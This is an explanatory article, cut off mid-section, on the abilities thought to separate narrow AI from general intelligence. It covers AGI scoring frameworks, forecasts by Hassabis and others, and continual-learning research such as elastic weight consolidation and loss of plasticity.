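# The sub-problems between narrow AI and human-level general intelligence

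## Narrow systems, general intelligence and what counts as a bottleneck

A narrow AI system can do one task or a small family of tasks. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across the range of human cognitive abilities. Many researchers think that getting from narrow AI to AGI requires solving particular problems. Published lists of these problems differ, but the most common entries are learning after training has ended, choosing abstractions to suit a context, joining perception to symbolic reasoning, modelling and acting in the physical world, and coordinating with other agents.

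Definitions of AGI also differ on which abilities count. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of five performance levels, on which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults in a wide range of non-physical tasks. A machine could meet that standard without being able to load a dishwasher. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, instead defines general intelligence as the ability to learn and use new skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Whether a problem stands in the way of AGI depends partly on which definition is used.

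### From chess engines to language models

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 is a clear case of a narrow system. It worked mainly by search, generating the legal moves, the possible replies and the replies to those, then scoring the positions at the end of each line. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) describes the method as massive, deep search in which learning played no large role. The program's skill did not carry over to any other task, and it could not have played even draughts, which uses the same board.

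A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. One such model can translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a tax rule, so it is not narrow in the old sense, but it is not clearly general either. RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark from a group of universities, has 42 simulated tasks, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score on it, ahead of models built for robots. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well on tasks that needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The specialised robot models were better at precise movements and worse at the "book smarts" tasks, so one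 of them might have ranked first if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

Naming what current AI systems lack is hard. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) says, "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why." It considers memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates and finds all of them debatable.

### How a language model works

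Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its average error over a text of *N* tokens is the loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁*, …, *xᵢ₋₁*)

Here *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it would be 4 in this example. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the network's weights, the learned numbers that set the strength of its connections, to lower the loss. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*,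 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this process as training a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. In Pachocki's account, most other techniques in modern AI use the intelligence that this one simple process produces.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. For a language model, the action is usually a written answer. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem, for example, a program checks which ones reach the right result, and training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest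 assistants, among other things. Reinforcement learning for games often uses self-play, in which an agent practises with or against copies of itself.

After training, the developer freezes the weights, so the numbers inside the network no longer change however many people use it. Developers do this because one fixed model can serve millions of users, safety tests apply only to the version tested, and further training on new material can damage what the network learned earlier. Lists of what AI still lacks therefore often include continual learning, which means learning from new experience after deployment without such damage.

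A model with frozen weights can still respond to new information placed in its context window, the text and other input it can use at one time. A user can paste in the rules of an unfamiliar card game and get sensible advice on a hand. The weights don't change, so the model won't have the rules in its next conversation unless something outside it has kept a record. Keeping such records is one job of the harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. When a language model repairs a program, the harness fetches the files, runs the commands the model writes and returns the error messages. The same model can produce quite different results with different harnesses, which complicates any claim about what "the model" can do.

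Symbolic systems, which are much older, apply stated rules to explicit symbols, as a logic engine or a proof checker does. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers into a diagnostic program as hundreds of if-then rules. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that the program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a symbolic system to try to get both the network's tolerance of messy input and the strictness of rules.

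A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. People seem to use one when they slow down before carrying a full cup over a doorstep. An agent with a good world model can simulate actions before choosing one, so it needs less trial and error in reality. Some researchers think an agent can acquire such a model only through embodiment, which means sensing and acting in the physical world through a body it has or controls.

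### Three claims in one word

A bottleneck is an ability that AGI requires, that current systems lack, and that they will not gain just by being made larger. Each of these three claims can be false on its own.

Necessity is the hardest to establish because humans are the only available example of general intelligence. A feature of human thinking may be a requirement for any general intelligence or an accident of how people evolved. Bakshi calls this working from a sample of one, and proposes to keep a candidate only if a system without it would fail across some substantial class of domains. Chess shows how researchers can mistake the human way of doing something for a requirement. Sutton recalls that many chess researchers had built their programs on human understanding of the game and, after Kasparov's defeat, objected that search "was not how people played chess". They were right, but a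 program didn't have to play the way people do to win.

Testing alone may not show whether current systems lack an ability, because a score reflects the test as well as the system. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, rose from 43.9% when the benchmark appeared in 2020 to 90.2% by 2025, and then stopped rising. The newsletter Understanding AI explained in 2026 that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Someone who saw only the plateau might have mistaken it for a limit of the models. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if its training text included the test questions.

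The claim about enlarging systems is a prediction, and it usually has to cover ordinary engineering as well as size. If an ability appears once developers add more data, a longer context window or a better harness, its absence was hardly a bottleneck.

Learning to drive is an example. In Florida, a learner under eighteen needs 50 supervised hours behind the wheel. The software of the robotaxi company Waymo has covered more than 200 million miles on roads, and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. One might conclude that the ability to learn a skill from a few dozen hours of practice is a bottleneck. But good driving doesn't require that ability. Waymo can copy its software into every car it owns, so slow learning adds to Waymo's costs without preventing good driving. The ability would matter more for a machine that had to pick up unfamiliar skills on the spot, with no mileage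 to draw on. Current systems probably lack it, though the comparison exaggerates the gap. The 200 million miles include everything the cars have driven in service, which may be far more than the software needed to reach a learner's standard, and the teenager starts with some sixteen years of experience seeing and moving. Finding out whether larger models need less practice would require training models of several sizes and comparing them, because the mileage figure alone can't settle it.

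Researchers have made claims of this kind for decades. Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for problems that would require general intelligence to solve, by analogy with NP-complete problems, where a fast method for any one would yield a fast method for all. Roman Yampolskiy later defined an AI-complete problem more formally as one that people can solve and that every other AI problem can be converted into with a reasonable amount of computation. Few AI problems are stated precisely enough to prove that they meet this definition, so the label has mostly reflected expert opinion. Researchers applied it to computer vision, natural language understanding and translation. Language models now translate well, so either translation never required general intelligence or systems that can translate are already part of the way towards it.

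### The case for general methods

Sutton's essay is the best-known statement of the view that no list of special ingredients is needed. It argues from a pattern in the history of AI, in which researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method that improves with computing power overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton says the pattern appeared in chess and then, twenty years later, in Go, where self-play also mattered. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced methods that searched for edges and other human-specified shapes.

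To Sutton, two kinds of general method, search and learning, seem to improve without limit as computing power grows. He argues that researchers should build in only these and let the machine find out the rest. He wants them to stop building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", a list that includes several of the supposed bottlenecks.

Each of Sutton's historical examples is a single task with a fairly clear measure of success, and board games also have exact rules that a computer can simulate with very little computation. Cooking in a stranger's kitchen has neither a clear measure of success nor exact rules to simulate. The vision example is a less clear win for general methods than it looks, since Sutton grants that the winning networks kept convolution (the same small pattern detector applied across the whole image) and certain invariances, which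 are human ideas about images. The prediction that general methods will win "eventually" is also difficult to refute. Sutton's essay does not imply that today's language models are enough, because he argues for learning in general, which could include a method that nobody has yet found.

Researchers disagree on that last question. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said before leaving the company in 2025 that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He is one of several researchers who have left large laboratories to pursue other designs. The publication Transformer, which quotes the remark, also reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Bakshi goes further than LeCun, arguing that general intelligence faces twenty-three separate constraints, some computational and others evolutionary, legal or economic, and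 that progress on one kind does not carry over to the rest. Bakshi also argues that rising benchmark scores cannot settle the question, because no benchmark covers all the constraints. That may be true, but the argument depends on those constraints being necessary for any general intelligence, and much of the support for them comes from human evolution and human institutions.

### Scale is more than size

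Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of training and design, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although arguments about scaling often focus on building larger networks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point the same day. He attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms but still called computing power an important foundation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, less than outsiders had generally assumed.

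Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with a general capability score makes the contribution of the second training stage visible. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models, where a lower loss means better prediction of text and a higher score means a more capable finished model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
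| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well but differ widely in capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but ranks third in capability. The differences in capability come largely from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used heavily to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is consistent with this explanation. It reports that the best scores on the research group's own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning spread.

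Pretraining is also still producing gains. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain.

Data matters as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and some design improvements show their value only in much larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent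 algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves a tenth of the computation in a modest run and three quarters in a huge one. Size and method are therefore hard to separate. A critic who said in 2023 that larger networks alone would never reason well may have been right about size but wrong to expect the weakness to last.

Evaluating a claimed bottleneck therefore requires knowing exactly what its proponents said was missing, which systems they said lacked it, how they tested for it, and whether the test itself could have caused the failure. If the result later changed, the cause might be a larger model, a different kind of training, a new harness, or the very component the critics had asked for, and these have different implications for the original claim. What the improved system still cannot do also matters.

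## Three lists of what is missing

Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later published. In 2018 Goertzel set out four steps from existing AI to human-level AGI, including combining neural networks with logic and giving the system a robot body. Steps like these describe how to build a machine, and they may be neither sufficient nor necessary for reaching AGI.

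Two newer lists name abilities that anyone can test in a system, whatever its design. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divide human cognition into ten abilities and score AI systems on them. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also propose ten, and deliberately leave open how a system achieves them. If a system without a logic engine or a body did well on every test, Goertzel's two components would be unnecessary, at least for those abilities.

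### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as an AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. The method can only detect abilities that vary from person to person, so it would miss one that nearly every adult has to the same degree, such as holding a conversation while walking. The theory might therefore omit something that all people have and machines lack.

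Each ability is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues split among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or want), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (discovering an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each guess). GPT-5 got 2 points for induction, full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7. The AGI score is the sum of the points for all ten abilities, which equals the average of their percentages.

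There is no fixed set of questions. A grader tries tasks of the specified kinds, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders could reach different totals for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these points to two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
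| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained, 10 came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not handle, and 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. The score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero because neither model retained anything new once a session ended. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 lack.

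### Averages and weakest links

Suppose a system gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its average is 90%, but it gets zero if the weakest ability sets the score. It also gets zero on the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, because a single zero makes the product zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn against relying on their own total. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

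The choice between these calculations depends on whether one ability can make up for another. An average lets ten extra points in mathematics fully offset ten lost in memory, while a minimum treats every ability as indispensable. Real work falls somewhere in between and varies by job, so no single formula is likely to be right for every pair of abilities. For example, a translator of novels doesn't need to tell a high note from a low one, but an interpreter does need to make out speech.

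Hendrycks and colleagues think current systems rely too much on strong abilities to cover for weak ones, which they call "capability contortions". Developers put a whole codebase into a long context window because the model can't store what it learned about the code yesterday. They also attach a search engine because the model can't reliably recall facts from its weights. In both cases the system appears more general than it is. The long context takes a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention, and in their view fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

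People also use workarounds. A doctor consults a patient's notes before an appointment, and nobody calls this an illusion of memory. To find out whether a workaround is good enough, evaluators can give a system with notes several weeks of work and see where it fails. Burnell and colleagues lean towards accepting such aids because they want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit that this makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also point out that a system that looks up historical dates online is showing how well it searches, so their human participants should have the same tools. Graders using the two approaches could disagree about whether an assistant that finds an address from that morning in a saved file has remembered it or looked it up.

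Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing one rule by averaging over many. The calculation uses the generalised mean, where *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the ability scores:

*Mₚ* = [(*s₁ᵖ* + … + *s₁₀ᵖ*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

*Mₚ* is the ordinary average at *p* = 1. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. *Mₚ* becomes the geometric mean at *p* = 0 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and it approaches the lowest score as *p* goes towards minus infinity. Fourati's measure is the average value of *Mₚ* between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above GPT-5's published total. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get about 38%.

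The measure does penalise imbalance, but its exact values are less meaningful than they seem because they depend on the number substituted for zero. Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to avoid making the whole geometric mean zero, which is why GPT-5 gets 16% despite scoring zero for memory storage. One thousandth would have been just as defensible and roughly doubled that figure. Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a 30% score for memory storage. The ordinary average would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

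The result also depends on how finely the list divides each ability. Fourati shows that using a weighted geometric mean within auditory processing lowers GPT-5's score there from 60% to about 1%. Though the model had full marks for recognising speech, it scored zero for phonetics, rhythm and music. A rule that lets a missing sense of rhythm cancel good speech recognition is surely too strict. Fourati supports the 24% by noting that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. But the percentages measure different things, so their closeness is weak evidence.

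### Comparing systems with people

Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, lists ten faculties and has no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning, suppressing habits and switching between tasks). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others.

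The evaluation has three stages. Researchers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones that an independent party has checked. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative, and everyone in it should have at least the equivalent of a secondary education. Finally, researchers calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentages.

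Under this scheme, a system has a significant weakness if it falls below the human median on even one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, but even with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all of them. Most educated adults would therefore have a significant weakness, so finding one in a machine wouldn't show that it lacked general intelligence.

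Burnell and colleagues plot profiles only for three hypothetical systems, partly because half the faculties lacked good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April, with results due on June 1. To produce a profile, someone would still have to give the winning tests to a large sample of people.

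### What each list leaves out

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, has a shorter list. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that in February he named inconsistency, long-term planning and continual learning as the remaining hurdles, and said AGI would come with "true creativity". He calls current systems "jagged" because they are excellent at some things and poor at others that seem easier. For example, a DeepMind model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but such models still made mistakes in elementary mathematics.

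| Possible gap | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Hassabis, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 10 points, under memory storage | Under learning and memory | Listed |
| Planning | 1 point, for short problems | Under executive functions | Listed, for long tasks |
| Consistency | No separate ability | A source of measurement error | Listed |
| Creativity | Partly, as fluency of ideas | No separate faculty | Listed |
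| Bodily skill | Excluded | One line, under generation | Part of AGI |
| Cooperation | No task with a partner | One line, under social skills | Not listed |

The row on planning shows that people can use the same word to mean very different things. GPT-5 had full marks for planning in 2025, yet Hassabis still considered long-term planning unsolved several months later. The sample problem from Hendrycks and colleagues is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. A model can solve that in one answer. Hassabis was talking about much longer tasks, in which a plan has to hold up when unexpected things happen.

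Consistency is missing from both lists of abilities, although Hassabis put it among the main obstacles. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him saying that models can fail at "quite elementary things" when someone words a question slightly differently. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts at a task can give very different results, but they count this as noise around an ability. For a user it may be the main problem, because a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, if the attempts are independent. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a 544-prompt benchmark for this weakness. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that it checks whether models can answer simple, everyday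 questions correctly every time.

Hassabis and the framework published by the company's own researchers treat creativity differently. Burnell and colleagues do not list it as a separate faculty because judgements of quality are subjective, and because novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They test some of its ingredients, such as producing a variety of distinct ideas, but Hassabis wants to see much more. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives the cut-off as 1901 and the target as Einstein's work of 1905. Few physicists could have passed either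 version, so the test sets a far higher standard than the "well-educated adult".

The largest omission is the body. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Their closest tasks are moving a virtual mouse quickly and choosing, from a picture, the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. Burnell and colleagues include motor control, but give it a single line, and they leave touch, smell and temperature for later versions. Mental and physical skills may not be fully separable, even if separating them makes testing easier. Someone closing a real suitcase has to notice that the zip has caught on a sleeve and decide whether to pull harder, which seems as cognitive as anything on the list. If this kind of judgement develops only through practice with real objects, as Goertzel's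 inclusion of a robot body suggests, a system could score 100% and still lack it.

Coordination with others gets only slightly more attention. Hendrycks and colleagues divide social skill among several abilities, with empathy under common sense, facial expressions under image captioning, and theory of mind under reasoning. One sample question is whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy. Someone can answer that correctly and still be bad at moving a sofa with a stranger, which requires both people to keep adjusting to each other. Burnell and colleagues list cooperation and negotiation among dozens of abilities, but give each only one sentence. Neither framework describes a task in which the system must work with a partner.

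### From lists to forecasts

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, base a forecast on the ten-ability list from *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote. They sort the advances still needed into three sizes: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" such as the first reasoning models of 2024, and a "paradigm shift" such as pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They conclude that one standard breakthrough, in continual learning, plus ordinary engineering should be enough.

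Khoja and Hiscott's case for ordinary engineering rests mainly on how fast scores were rising. On part of a spatial reasoning benchmark called SPACE, GPT-4o got 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 got 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. GPT-5 gave made-up answers to more than 30% of questions on a factual test, but Anthropic's models did so much less often, so the problem seemed tractable. They attribute the weakness in hearing largely to companies' priorities.

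The argument is weakest on world models. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models were barely above chance in 2025. With no upward trend to extend, Khoja and Hiscott relied on the general tendency of AI progress to improve many abilities at once. Their confidence that continual learning needs only a standard breakthrough is also a judgement about research nobody had yet done.

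Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The high threshold partly solves the problem with averaging, because a model with no long-term memory storage could score at most 90%, and even a model that was perfect elsewhere would need more than half of the memory points to pass 95%. In a note on a later repost of his article with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast.

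Hassabis's timeline for AGI has shortened quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025, suggested around 2030 in May 2026, and said two to three years in October. The later end of his range moved from about 2035 to 2029 in ten months. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in October, according to Free Press Journal. Part of the reason is progress with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. But he also said that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

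Hassabis may have changed his definition of AGI as well as his date for it. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him at Davos in January describing AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, to which he would "add in physical intelligence". The October reports mention only the cognitive part. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for neural networks, accepts the January definition and expects no AGI this decade.

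Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, as did Khoja. The two agree on a list of ten abilities but differ sharply about when machines will have them. This is partly because Marcus now includes physical abilities, which Khoja's forecast leaves out. The rest of the difference is probably a disagreement about how hard the remaining research will be, which a list of abilities can't settle.

### Abilities and real work

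Neither framework measures how well a system does a job. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. Burnell and colleagues caution that tests of separate faculties can't replace trials on the work people want done. They expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with little social understanding to struggle in complicated dealings with people. But they say researchers still need to show how much each faculty matters in practice.

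Without that evidence, any weighting of the abilities is partly guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, but give it the same 10 points as hearing. They chose equal weights to favour breadth, and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. A new employee learns what an organisation considers good work through months of corrections, so an assistant in the same position would probably need memory far more than a sense of rhythm.

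The frameworks also treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues include it among their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to measure it, but keep it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The distinction hardly matters for a self-driving car, because recognising a hazard too late is as bad as missing it.

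## Learning that continues after training

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because its weights are frozen. Developers could instead keep training a network on the data it encounters in use, but this tends to cause two problems. The network may lose old skills as it gains new ones (catastrophic forgetting), or it may gradually become bad at learning anything new (loss of plasticity). A remedy for one problem does not necessarily help with the other.

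### Forgetting in a network with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its output is *w*. The right answer is 2 for task A and 6 for task B, and the loss on each task is the squared error. Training on A brings *w* to 2. If training then continues on B alone with a step size of 0.25, gradient descent moves *w* from 2 to 4, then to 5, then to 5.5, and on towards 6. Each update is calculated only from the loss on B, so nothing stops the loss on A from rising from 0 towards 16 as the loss on B falls towards 0.

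Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a partial remedy, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the earlier task. In slightly simpler notation than that of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), the network now minimises:

*L*(*w*) = *B*(*w*) + (*λ*/2) Σ *Fᵢ* (*wᵢ* − *aᵢ*)²

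*B*(*w*) is the ordinary loss on task B, *aᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after training on A, and *λ* sets the overall strength of the penalty. *Fᵢ* estimates how much task A depends on weight *i*. To calculate it, researchers run examples from task A through the network and average the squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights that matter more to task A.

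If *λF* is 2 in the one-weight example, *w* settles at 4, a compromise that leaves both tasks with a loss of 4. The method does better when the network has spare capacity. Suppose the output for task B is *w* + *v*, where *v* is a second weight that task A never uses. Ordinary training from *w* = 2 and *v* = 0 moves both weights equally and stops at *w* = 4 and *v* = 2, which solves B but spoils A. With the penalty, only *v* moves, and the network ends at *w* = 2 and *v* = 4, which solves both. In a real network, each protected task leaves fewer weights free to move, so strongly protecting old skills can make new ones harder to learn.

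Continual learning already works in some narrow systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. Factory machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining from scratch is often infeasible. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. However, the model did the same job throughout, whereas an assistant would have to learn new tasks as its employer's needs changed.

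### Networks that stop learning

Researchers first noticed loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed it systematically in modern networks.

Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 classes to make a long sequence of small tasks. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then school buses from stop signs. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder over time. The researchers did not retest the network on old pairs, so forgetting could not lower its score.

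The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to, and in some cases below, that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers to build up features. The decline occurred across a wide range of step sizes and network designs, though these affected when it began.

A second experiment started with five classes of small images and added five more at a time until there were 100. The researchers kept training the network on the old classes, again so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first, the network that had learned in stages did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

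In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk by reinforcement learning. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant adapted worse and worse. But even when the friction never changed, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. A reinforcement learner's data changes as its behaviour changes, so even a fixed environment can require continual learning.

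In the failing networks, many units (artificial neurons) had become dormant, almost never producing a significant output. Others had become near-copies of each other, and in several experiments the weights had grown steadily. Dohare and colleagues explain this as a loss of variety. A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond to many different things, some of which turn out to be useful. Gradient descent then reduces this variety without restoring it. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse. Pulling all the weights slightly towards zero at each step often helped.

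### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the loss. Continual backpropagation adds a small amount of replacement to it. The algorithm keeps a utility score, *u*, for every hidden unit:

*u* ← 0.99 *u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ |*wₖ*|

Here *h* is the unit's current output and the *wₖ* are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at that step. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer hardly uses its output. Each update then goes as follows:

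1. The network makes a prediction, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights.
2. The algorithm adds one to each unit's age and updates its utility.
3. In each layer, it counts the units older than a set age, multiplies that number by a tiny replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total passes one, it picks the least useful of those older units and subtracts one from the total.
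5. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its age and utility.

Because the new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, adding it does not change the network's output. The zero weights also give it the lowest utility in its layer, so the age limit gives it time to become useful before the algorithm can replace it. In the 100-class experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced about one of those units every 200 updates.

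This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in both image experiments. Combined with a slight pull of the weights towards zero, it also kept the ant walking. Neural networks therefore do not inevitably lose plasticity. But these experiments did not test whether the method prevents forgetting. It could conceivably make forgetting worse, because the utility score mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates, and a unit used only for an old task may look useless while the network is learning a new one.

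### Does size help?

Dohare and colleagues could not run a systematic study on large language models because a single training run costs millions of dollars. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) took a step toward such a study by training eight models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the table that represents tokens). Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it.

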